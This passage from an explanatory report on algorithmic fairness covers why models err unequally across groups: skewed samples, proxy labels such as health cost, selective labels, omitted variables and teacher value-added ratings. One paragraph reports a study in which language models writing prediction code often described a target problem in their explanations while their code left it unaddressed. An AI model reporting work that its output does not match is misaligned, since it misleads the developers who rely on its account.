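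- **A link that holds only in the sample.** Suppose a hospital takes its pneumonia scans from a men's ward and its healthy scans from a maternity clinic. A model can score well on these data by recognising men, and will then miss pneumonia in women elsewhere.

More records from the same source would help with the first problem but leave the other two as they were.

### Selection bias in hospital records

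Selection bias is distortion that arises when inclusion in the data depends on the variables under study. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, trained a model to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The model used staff notes from each patient's first 48 hours, so the researchers included only patients who stayed longer than that. This is reasonable for predicting later deaths, but a hospital that used such a model on new arrivals could make serious errors.

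Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients from each of two groups, and 150 patients in each group die. In group A, 30 of those deaths happen in the first 48 hours. In group B, 90 do, perhaps because its members reach hospital later in their illness. If the records leave out patients who die in the first 48 hours, and nobody goes home within that time, they contain 970 patients from A with 120 deaths (12.4%) and 910 from B with 60 deaths (6.6%). Group B looks about half as likely to die, although the true risk is 15% in both groups. Ten times as many records from this hospital would give the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error. Only the full admissions log would reveal the problem. Lenders have a similar problem because they learn who repays only from the applicants they accepted.

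### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues also worked out a general way to diagnose unequal errors. They split each group's error rate into three parts, so that the gap between two groups is a sum of three differences:

gap = |(noise A − noise B) + (bias A − bias B) + (variance A − variance B)|

Suppose we train the same kind of model many times, each time on a different random sample of the same size. The main prediction for a record is the answer that most of these models give. The optimal prediction is the best one possible from the recorded features.

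Noise is the error that remains with the optimal prediction. If 30% of patients with identical records die, "survives" is the optimal prediction for them, and it is wrong 30% of the time. Bias, in the statistical sense rather than the sense of prejudice, measures how much the main prediction differs from the optimal one. Variance measures how often a single model departs from the main prediction because of the particular sample it learned from.

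When a model predicts a quantity, its average squared error is the sum of bias, variance and noise. Yes-or-no predictions need weights because two mistakes can cancel out. Suppose 80% of the models predict survival for the patients above and 20% predict death. The average error is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%. Bias is zero because the majority gives the optimal answer, and variance is 20%. Noise contributes 18 points instead of 30 because the models that predict death are right about the patients who die. The general formula multiplies noise by 2p − 1, where p is the share of models that give the optimal answer, so the weight here is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Where the majority is wrong, the formula subtracts variance instead of adding it, because a model that differs from the majority gives the optimal answer.

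Each term calls for a different remedy:

| Term | Why it differs between groups | How to estimate it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The recorded features predict the outcome better in one group | Only roughly, for example by checking how often very similar records have different outcomes | Measure more variables |
| Bias | The model is too simple to fit both groups | Hard to measure alone, but comparing two models shows which has the larger difference in bias, since noise does not depend on the model | Use a more flexible or different kind of model |
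| Variance | One group has fewer or more varied examples, and the model is flexible enough to follow their quirks | Retrain on resampled data and see how much the predictions change | Collect more examples |

Chen and colleagues also proved that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected errors in both unless it receives additional information or has more bias or variance than the optimal predictor. The errors are equal only if differences in bias and variance exactly offset the difference in noise, which is impossible for the optimal predictor because it has no bias or variance.

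If the lowest achievable error is 10% for group A and 14% for group B, the model can equalise them only by raising A's error to at least 14%. Many fairness methods in effect do this. Chen and colleagues consider it unjustifiable in clinical work to randomise some predictions to equalise errors. They accept a trade-off between accuracy and fairness only when the model is already close to optimal and nobody can measure anything further.

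### Learning curves by group

To find out whether more data would help, an analyst can train the model on samples of increasing size and plot each group's error. The resulting learning curve usually approaches the form

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of examples, α and β set how high the curve starts and how fast it falls, and δ is the floor that it approaches. The floor consists of noise plus any bias that remains however much data the model gets.

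Suppose that each group's error is n^(−1/2) + 0.10, where n is the number of training examples from that group and 0.10 is a floor that more examples can't lower. Group A has 10,000 examples and an error of 11%. Group B has 400 and an error of 15%. The table shows what happens as developers collect more examples of B while A stays at 11%. The last two columns repeat the calculation with a floor of 13% for B instead of 10%.

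| Examples of B | Error for B, floor 10% | Gap, in points | Error for B, floor 13% | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15% | 4 | 18% | 7 |
| 1,600 | 12.5% | 1.5 | 15.5% | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 11% | 0 | 14% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.1% | −0.9 | 13.1% | 2.1 |

With equal floors, the first 1,200 extra records on B close most of the gap. Closing the remaining 1.5 points takes another 8,400 records, because halving the part of the error above the floor requires four times the data. With unequal floors, the gap never falls below 2 points however much data developers collect on B, and it returns to 3 if they also collect unlimited data on A. Only a better model or more informative variables could lower B's floor.

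The floor is hard to estimate in practice because the curve is mostly still falling at ordinary sample sizes. Chen and colleagues found in simulated data that extrapolating from small samples gave poor estimates of the floor. They also showed that two groups' curves can cross twice, so the group with more errors at one sample size may have fewer at another.

### Income, intensive care and book reviews

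Chen and colleagues tried the method on three datasets, the first of which was a US census sample of 32,561 people. They trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, without using sex as an input. It missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men, although the figure for women had a wide margin of error, at 6.4 points either way. The gap between these false negative rates fell by 40% as the training sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. A developer with 1,000 records could therefore have narrowed the gap by collecting more data, without the loss of accuracy from altering the model to equalise its errors.

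The fitted curves suggested that even unlimited data of the same kind would leave gaps between men and women of about 4 points in false negatives and 8 points in false positives. The false positive gap was already about that size, with rates of 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women. Unequal noise probably explains part of the remaining gaps. One method put the lowest achievable overall error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women.

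The researchers then searched for the group with the widest gap between women and men. Among executives and managers, who made up 12% of the sample, the false negative rate was 0.412 for women and 0.157 for men. In all other occupations, it was 0.543 for women and 0.461 for men. The researchers suggested that the recorded features account for managers' pay better among men than among women. If so, splitting "manager" into finer job categories would help more than adding records, but this remained a hypothesis.

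The intensive-care data came from 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital. The model did best for Hispanic patients, who made up about 3% of the total, and worst for those recorded as "Other". Group size alone cannot explain this, because white patients made up 71%. Mortality does not fully explain it either, because Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but had very different error rates.

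More data reduced errors in every group and narrowed some gaps between groups. But among patients whose notes mentioned cancer, error rates ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for patients in the "Other" group, and the learning curves suggested that more records would not help. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead.

The third model predicted the star rating of 13,244 book reviews from their text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the average squared error was 0.358 for those and 0.224 for books by men. The two error floors were almost identical, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, which suggests that noise didn't cause the gap. The researchers also kept 1,939 reviews of men's books and increased the number of reviews of women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for women's books fell far below the error for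 men's.

They took this as a sign that collecting more reviews of women's books could remove the gap. However, the test added no reviews. It removed some reviews of men's books and used a simpler model than the one that produced the original figures. The improvement may therefore owe as much to the changed balance or the change of model as to the number of reviews of women's books.

### Face recognition since Gender Shades

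The best-known example of unequal errors blamed on training data comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru also showed that two standard collections of test photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned people. They could not inspect the companies' training data, so they could only infer that it caused the unequal errors. The programs they tested are long out of date, and classifying a face by sex is a different task from recognising whose face it is.

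The study prompted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, to test face recognition by demographic group, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In 2019, NIST reported that most algorithms performed differently across groups. Its current results cover false negatives, where an algorithm fails to match two photos of the same person, and false positives, where it matches photos of two different people. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), the gaps between groups are much larger for false positives, which are generally more common for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and very young.

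The size of the gap in error rates depends heavily on the algorithm. NIST searched a database of border photographs for people who were not in it and counted how often each algorithm returned a match anyway. One algorithm returned false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

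Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, which gave the algorithm more chances to confuse the East Asian women. Allowing for this reduces the gap to about 60-fold. Comparing photos in pairs avoids the problem. In one such test, an algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, compared with 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35.

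NIST attributes the false positives to developers who neither train on diverse data nor train their algorithms to equalise the rates. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's results page for comparisons between pairs of photos, says more cautiously that under-representation "can" cause them. NIST tests finished products without seeing how developers trained them, so its results cannot distinguish the effect of unrepresentative data from that of failing to equalise the rates. Its 2019 tests offered some indirect support for the role of training data, because some algorithms developed in Asia showed no comparable gap between Asian and white faces. False negatives often result instead from poor photography, such as underexposure of dark skin or a camera that nobody adjusts for a very tall person.

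These gaps persist even though face recognition has become far more accurate. In *Face Recognition*, a NIST talk in June, Grother (2026) reported broad gains since 2017 but still listed demographics among the caveats. One algorithm in the talk returned a false match in 1 of every 16 searches for East Asian women who were not in the database.

The National Physical Laboratory (2025) found a similar problem when it tested the program British police have used to search the Police National Database. At a lower setting, the program's false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

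The software dated from 2020, and its maker had updated it several times since. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. But in November 2026, police inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities as suspects, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

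### When a group's share matters

Experiments that change only the mix of groups in the training data can isolate the data's effect, which tests of finished products cannot do. In 2020, Agostina Larrazabal and colleagues trained networks to diagnose disease from chest X-rays, varying the share of women in the training images from none to all. The networks diagnosed each sex less accurately when it was absent or scarce in the training images. This is good evidence that under-representation can cause unequal errors by itself.

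In 2021, Esther Rolf and colleagues proposed a learning curve that allows groups to learn from one another:

error = a × (examples of the group)^(−p) + b × (all examples)^(−q) + floor

If the first term dominates, the group needs more examples of its own. If the second dominates, almost any extra record helps, and the group's share of the data hardly matters. The worked example above in effect left out the second term. Chen and colleagues had found signs of such shared learning when they trained a separate model for each group and errors rose in both, because each model had less data to learn from.

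*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) offers a way to predict which situation applies. It hypothesizes that the effect of changing two groups' shares of the training data depends on how separate the groups are in the model's internal representations, the numbers into which it converts each image or text. If the groups overlap, what the model learns from one carries over to the other, and changing their shares makes little difference. If they are clearly separate, shares matter more. The paper proves this under certain assumptions and reports that it matched results across diverse datasets and models. The results did not match the common belief that more data always helps a scarce or badly served group. A developer could therefore check how separate the groups are before paying for new data. The estimate is unreliable when a group is very small, which is often why a developer would want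 more data.

*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) found that two common rules for choosing extra data failed for intensive care data. The first is to add data that raise a group's share, but the study found no statistically significant relationship between the change in share and the change in performance for any group. The second is to choose the source with the most patients from that group, but this number did not predict the benefit either. Adding all the available data was not always best. One likely reason is that new sources differ from the original in their patients, equipment or record-keeping. A learning curve assumes that new records come from the same population as the old ones, so it cannot predict how another hospital's data will affect performance.

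Balancing can also fail because it uses the wrong groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports a test modelled on a real problem with chest X-rays. The training data contained a misleading link that was absent from the test data and more common in some groups than in others. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a model may learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse, and then miss patients who have not yet been treated. If the link between drain and disease is stronger in the men's training scans than in the women's, the model's accuracy may differ by sex.

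The paper argues that finding a disparity between certain groups does not justify using those groups to correct it, and that doing so can make matters worse. This applies to the obvious fixes of balancing men and women or giving the worse-served sex more weight in training. In the drain example, equal numbers of men and women would leave the misleading link between drains and collapsed lungs in place. The developers would do better to add scans of collapsed lungs without drains and of healthy lungs with drains.

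## How can the prediction target or the labels be the cause?

If a label misrepresents one group, a model can put that group at a disadvantage even when it predicts the label equally well for everyone. Developers may have chosen an outcome that measures the wrong thing, or the people who supplied the labels may have been prejudiced. Earlier decisions may also have determined whose outcomes could be observed.

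### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The best-documented example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). "High-risk care management" programmes give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, the algorithm gives every patient a risk score to help select who enrols. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

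The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but did not use race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, label and scores, as well as the patients' later health records. Outsiders almost never have all of this data.

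"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" first compared the health of Black and white patients to whom the algorithm gave the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. The score therefore understated Black patients' needs, but this comparison did not show why.

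The researchers then compared patients' later costs at the same score. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm was close to calibrated on cost, its own label, so an auditor who checked only how accurately it predicted cost would have passed it.

The explanation came from comparing the costs of equally ill patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. In a causal graph, illness and race both point to the care a patient receives, which points to cost. An accurate prediction of cost therefore tends to rank a Black patient below an equally ill white patient.

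The study could not establish why hospitals spent less on Black patients. Lack of insurance cannot be the reason, since all the patients were insured. The researchers suggest poverty, which makes it harder to travel or take time off work, along with distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudice. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, in which those who saw a Black doctor took up more preventive care.

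### What a different label changed

To estimate the harm, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a ranking without the racial gap in health. They swapped healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The result came from these swaps rather than from a model. The swaps used patients' actual illnesses, which a model can only predict, and never brought in a sicker white patient from below the threshold.

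The researchers also trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the roughly 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
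| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it selected. The new group accounted for less of the spending but more of the illness. Only the label differed between the two models, which is strong evidence that it caused much of the disparity.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the racial disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised their share to 26.9%.

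The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it changed only the model's label, to one that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

A later audit, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined which patients the score underrated. It used synthetic records that Obermeyer's team had released and converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, almost exactly the actual average of 1.36. But the score predicted 0.78 too few conditions for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the records, and too many for healthier patients.

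That underrated third contained 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of white patients'. The racial gap therefore came partly from the score underrating very ill people of both races, and partly from it underrating Black patients more within that group. A new model trained on cost made errors in the same parts of the data, while one trained on chronic conditions had no detectable error in any part.

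Other medical targets also measure the use of care instead of the need for it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) reviews four models that predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. A patient who needs to return but cannot get there looks the same in the data as one who has recovered. Wang and colleagues found no study comparing these models' performance for Black and white patients, so the size of any resulting disparity is unknown.

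### Labels that record prejudice

The hospital's cost figures were accurate, but they measured something other than illness. In other datasets, the label is somebody's judgement, such as a supervisor's rating or an admissions reader's score, and it includes that person's prejudice. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) treats such a label as Y + B, an applicant's true merit plus a bias that depends on sex. Suppose somebody rewrites a woman's application with a man's name and pronouns. The model's score then changes by:

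change under an unbiased label + (average B for men − average B for women) × (change in the probability that the applicant is a man)

The information the model receives determines the probability that the person is a man. If readers give men half a point more than equally good women, and the rewriting raises that probability from 20% to 80%, the prejudice adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points. It would add nothing if the model's information did not reveal sex at all, which is one reason extra variables can make label bias worse. Testing the model against the readers' scores would not expose the problem, because the model would reproduce them faithfully.

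Arrest records have a similar weakness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that police tend to concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, which biases US crime data against Black people. ProPublica's error rates for COMPAS are also based on new charges, so they count defendants whose later offences went undetected as not having reoffended.

### Outcomes known only for some people

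Even accurate outcomes may be available only for people who received a particular earlier decision. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the standard example, bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns what that person would have done on release. The problem is hardest to correct when the decision-makers used information they did not record.

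Suppose 1,000 low-income people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to a bank for loans, and 70% of each group would repay. The loan officers know many people in group A and can often tell who is reliable, but they don't write this down. They know nobody in group B, so their choices there are no better than chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 500 | 200 |
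| Repaid, among those accepted | 450 (90%) | 140 (70%) |
| Would have repaid, among those refused | 250 (50%) | 560 (70%) |

The bank's records contain only the accepted loans. A model trained on them predicts a repayment rate of 90% for low-income applicants from A and 70% for those from B. It can do this without data on anyone's group if postcode is a good enough proxy. If the bank then lends to everyone with a predicted rate of at least 80%, it will accept all the low-income applicants from A and none from B, although the two groups are equally reliable.

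Testing the model on past loans would not reveal the mistake, because its predictions match the outcomes of those loans in both groups. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained this way predicts something other than what was intended. Here, it predicts whether an applicant will repay given that a loan officer chose to accept them.

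Without further assumptions, the bank can calculate only a range for each group's true repayment rate. Group A's rate would be 45% if everyone the bank refused would have defaulted, and 95% if they would all have repaid. For group B, the range is 14% to 94%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also derives ranges for cases where decision-makers saw information that wasn't recorded. To get a single figure, an analyst must assume that no unrecorded factor affected both acceptance and repayment, and that everyone had some chance of acceptance.

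*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops another approach, which uses differences between decision-makers. If a bank assigned applicants to officers at random, for example, a lenient officer's records would show what happened to people whom a strict officer would have refused.

Selective labels can even reverse a model's ranking. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) examines models that use electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to detect a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm the diagnosis with an invasive test, which patients with normal ECGs usually get only if something else, such as their symptoms, worries the doctor. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to be ill, and a model trained on them can learn to treat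 a normal ECG as a sign of illness.

The researchers used AUC to measure how well the models ranked patients. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Three models reached 0.74 to 0.77 when predicting which tested patients would receive a stent or bypass. Among untested patients, they reached only 0.38 to 0.48 when predicting a major cardiac event within 30 days. Part of that drop may come from the change in the predicted outcome.

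A second experiment kept the outcome the same and varied the training label. Among untested patients, models trained on types of heart attack that tend to show on an ECG reached 0.68 to 0.71. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, reached 0.31. Schubert and colleagues did not compare demographic groups. But if doctors test one group less readily, more of its members will be among the untested patients, for whom such a model is misleading.

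Some datasets record untested patients as healthy, which hides the fact that their outcomes are missing. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem. Suppose 20% of each group has a disease, and doctors test 80% of the ill patients in group A but only 40% in group B. With a perfect test, the records will show rates of 16% and 8%. A model that reproduces those rates will look accurate but miss more of the illness in group B.

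### Telling distorted labels from thin data

In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) developed AEquity to tell distorted labels from thin sampling. The method needs only a small sample and measures how easily a model can learn the patterns in each group's records. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then reconstructs it, and calculates a value, AEq, from the curvature of the network's learning curve. AEq is the base-2 logarithm of an estimated sample size, so an increase of 1 means twice as many examples.

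The method has three steps:

1. For each possible label, calculate AEq separately for each group's members in the same category, such as "high cost". A large difference suggests that the label picks out different kinds of patient in each group. Choose the label with the smallest difference.
2. Calculate AEq for the groups combined. If it is no higher than the value for the better-represented group, the main problem is thin sampling, and developers should collect balanced data.
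3. If the combined value rises, or moves towards the higher of the two, one group's records are more varied. Developers should collect more data from that group.

The team first tried AEquity on the care-management case, using 1,024 patients. When they defined high risk by total cost, AEq differed by 0.47 between Black and white patients, equivalent to about 1.4 times as many examples. When they defined it by chronic conditions, there was no significant difference. With 3% of the available data, AEquity thus identified the label that Obermeyer and colleagues had already found to be less biased.

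The second test used chest X-rays and measured the gap in AUC between Black and white patients for nine diagnostic findings. With one network, AEquity-guided data collection narrowed the gaps by 29% to 96.5%. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the gap fell from 6.4% to 0.6%. The gap narrowed least for consolidation, in which air spaces in the lung fill with fluid or other material, and the AUC for this finding fell in both groups.

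The benefit was smaller with a larger, more accurate network. For four of the nine findings, AEquity led to no change in the mix of patients. The widest gap, for pneumothorax (air around the lung), fell only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The team could not test for label bias in the X-rays because it lacked a more reliable set of diagnoses to compare with the recorded ones.

The third dataset was a US health survey of 47,261 people, which the team used to predict deaths. AEq differed between Black and white participants by 1.00 for death within one year and by 0.60 for death within five, so the researchers chose the five-year label. They also prioritised data from Black participants, and the gap in AUC fell by up to 80%. However, the reported AEq values for the five-year label were 7.0 for white participants, 6.6 for Black participants and 7.0 for both together. Under the method's own rule, these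 values mean that more data was needed from white participants.

This test also shows that AEq can differ between groups without any error in the label, because death, whether over one year or five, is among the most reliable outcomes to record. A difference in AEq means that people in the same category differ between groups, which could reflect a distorted label or a real difference in health. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that AEquity cannot confirm an underlying cause, such as poor access to care, unless the data include it.

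### Checking the target before training

Someone still has to decide what the label should measure. Adebamowo and colleagues propose ten questions for journal editors, reviewers and committees that control access to data. One is whether a proxy tracks the intended quantity in every population where the model will be used. Another is whether a negative label could mean that no test was done. They have not studied whether reviewers who use the questions catch more faults.

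In another case, a better label revealed a disparity. Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict how much pain patients felt from their knee X-rays. The model's measure of severity accounted for substantially more of the racial disparity in pain than radiologists' standard grades did.

Developers now often ask AI systems to write their prediction models, and may leave the choice of target to the AI. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a related problem, in which past decisions changed the recorded outcomes. For example, a child-welfare agency wants to know a child's risk if it does not intervene. But some children in its records received help that lowered their risk, so a model trained on all the records may rate similar children as safe. One remedy is to train only on cases without intervention, which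 works only if no unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and the outcome.

Without a hint, the five newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote suitable code in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care responses. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not address it. When the prompt described in plain language how decisions affected outcomes, the success rate rose to at least 99%.

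The health-care task used a modified version of Obermeyer's synthetic data with cost as the outcome, so even the code that Zhang and Coston accepted as correct would have predicted cost instead of illness. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect proxy and leave the handling of proxies to future research.

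## What happens when relevant variables are left out?

A model can be unfair even when its labels are accurate and its data is well balanced, because it may lack a variable that affects the outcome. For example, a system that rates teachers by their pupils' progress may have no data on poverty, and will then give teachers lower ratings for the effects of hardship at home. A variable can also be missing from an audit. The system's decisions stay the same, but the auditor may report discrimination that does not exist or overlook real discrimination.

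### The omitted-variable formula

Both mistakes follow the same arithmetic. Suppose an outcome depends on two things:

outcome = constant + b × group + c × other variable

Here, group is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, b is the true effect of group, and c is the effect of the other variable. If that variable is on average f higher in the group marked 1, an analyst who leaves it out will measure a gap of b + c × f. In words:

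estimated group effect = true group effect + (effect of the omitted variable × its average difference between the groups)

The part in brackets is the omitted-variable bias. It is zero if the missing variable has no effect on the outcome or has the same average in both groups. When the analysis includes other variables, f is the difference that remains after adjusting for them, so including a good substitute for the missing variable reduces the bias.

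Suppose disadvantage lowers a pupil's expected gain in test scores by 5 points a year. Two equally good teachers have classes that are 80% and 20% disadvantaged. A model that leaves out disadvantage will rate the first teacher 3 points lower, because (−5) × (0.8 − 0.2) = −3. If teachers from an ethnic minority more often work in poor districts, their ratings will be lower on average, even though the model has no data on teachers' ethnicity.

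In an audit, the same formula can produce a false alarm or hide real discrimination. Suppose a bank treats both groups alike, and a good payment history raises an applicant's chance of a loan by 40 percentage points. If 70% of group A and 50% of group B have such a history, an audit that omits this variable will find a gap of 40 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −8 points for group B. Now suppose another bank lowers every group B applicant's chance by 8 points. If 70% of group B and 50% of group A have good histories, the audit will find a gap of −8 + 40 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0 and miss the discrimination.

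Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, expect most audits to have some omitted-variable bias. Auditors can rarely measure everything that matters to a decision, and most of what they miss probably varies at least slightly with race or sex.

### New York's teacher ratings

The incidents that Shams and colleagues could not classify include the dispute over New York's teacher ratings. New York has had two disputed rating systems, one run by the city and one by the state.

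The city's Teacher Data Reports ranked teachers by their pupils' progress in maths and English. In February 2012, the city released the rankings of 18,000 named teachers after their union had run out of legal options, according to WNYC's *City Teacher Data Reports Are Released* (2012). According to Chalkbeat's *City releases teacher data reports and a slew of caveats* (2012), the city had already stopped producing the reports, and officials said it had never meant them for the public or for high-stakes decisions.

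The rankings were very imprecise. The Shanker Institute's *Reign Of Error* reports that the average range of uncertainty was 35 percentile points in maths and 53 in English. The city still used the same cut-offs to label every teacher, so anyone from the 5th to the 24th percentile was "below average". The institute's analyst instead called teachers above or below average only if their range of uncertainty excluded the midpoint. With one year of data, this method changed about 13% of the labels in maths and almost 30% in English.

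This kind of imprecision is mostly due to chance, so more data reduces it. The ranges were about a quarter narrower with five years of data than with one. But more data does not reduce omitted-variable bias. If a school gives the same teacher the most disadvantaged class every year, the model's rating will be wrong in the same way every year, and a longer record will only make the wrong rating look more certain.

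The state's system led to a court case, *Matter of Lederman v King* (2016). Sheri Lederman, who taught fourth grade in Great Neck, scored 14 out of 20 for her pupils' growth in 2012–13 and 1 out of 20 the next year. The second score gave her a rating of "Ineffective", although her pupils' results had barely changed and they met state standards at about twice the average rate for New York. One of her expert witnesses made an omitted-variable argument. She said the model did not try to control for school, classroom or home conditions and used crude measures of poverty, disability and language.

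The state replied that Lederman was confusing achievement with growth. It calculated that 26 of 32 pupils had done worse than similar pupils elsewhere. It also identified the 100 teachers whose pupils had earlier scores most similar to those of Lederman's pupils. The model had rated 85 of these teachers effective or better and 3 ineffective.

The judge found Lederman's rating arbitrary, citing evidence of bias against teachers of very strong or very weak pupils, the small size of her class, and the unexplained fall in her score from 14 to 1. He objected most to a rule that put fixed percentages of teachers in each category even if every pupil in the state improved. He also accepted that high-performing pupils had little room to show growth. One of Lederman's pupils had a top score in third grade and then got 64 questions right and two wrong in fourth grade. The model had predicted an even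 higher score, so the pupil's growth counted as 27 out of 100. The judge did not list missing home or school variables among his reasons.

The ruling cancelled only Lederman's score. The state had meanwhile suspended the use of such scores in evaluations, which made her wider challenge moot. According to Education Week (2016), the ruling was apparently the first in which a court sided with a teacher in such a dispute. The case shows that a rating can be unreliable for several reasons at once, but not how much omitted variables contributed.

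### How biased are such ratings?

Economists have tried to measure that contribution directly. They ask how well a teacher's "value added" rating would predict results if schools assigned pupils at random. If teachers with ratings one point higher would raise pupils' scores by only 0.85 points more, the "forecast bias" is 15%.

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, combined school records on more than 2.5 million pupils with tax data on their parents. Their model for rating teachers left out family income, retirement savings and the mother's age at birth, and they found that this caused a forecast bias of at most 0.3%.

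The bias was so small because the model included each pupil's earlier test scores. Children of richer parents had slightly higher-rated teachers, but this link disappeared among pupils with the same scores the year before. Including earlier scores had therefore reduced f in the formula almost to zero. Models that left out earlier scores had a forecast bias of more than 40%.

The tax data could not rule out other missing variables, such as a parent's persistence in asking for a particular teacher, so Chetty and colleagues looked at what happened when teachers changed schools or grades. If the ratings are accurate, the arrival of a highly rated teacher should raise the next class's scores by the predicted amount. The actual change was very close to the prediction, with a forecast bias of 2.6% and an upper limit on that bias of 9.1%.

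Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the analysis in North Carolina and at first got almost the same result. He then checked whether changes in staff were linked to pupils' scores from the year before, which new teachers cannot have affected. When the average teacher rating rose by one point, those earlier scores rose by 0.144 points. Better-rated teachers were arriving along with better-prepared pupils, which made the ratings look more accurate than they were. After adjusting for this, he put the forecast bias at about 15%.

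Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) replied, in a paper also titled *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, that the method creates this correlation. They estimate ratings partly from earlier test scores, so a chance rise in those scores affects both the ratings and the scores they are compared with. They reproduced Rothstein's findings in simulated data that met all their assumptions. Rothstein had anticipated this objection and found the same pattern when he replaced earlier scores with predictions from characteristics such as race and eligibility for free school lunches. The two sides did not reach agreement.

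The difference between 3% and 15% is smaller in practice than the argument makes it seem, since both are far below the 40% that results from leaving out earlier scores. However, these are averages, so a teacher who specialises in pupils with unusual needs could still get a very inaccurate rating. Rothstein also notes that the models schools use generally have fewer controls than the one in these studies.

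### Deleting the protected attribute

Developers often respond to a disparity by removing race or sex from the model's features. This rarely removes the attribute's influence, because other features act as proxies for it. The care-management algorithm, for instance, produced a racial disparity even though it never used race.

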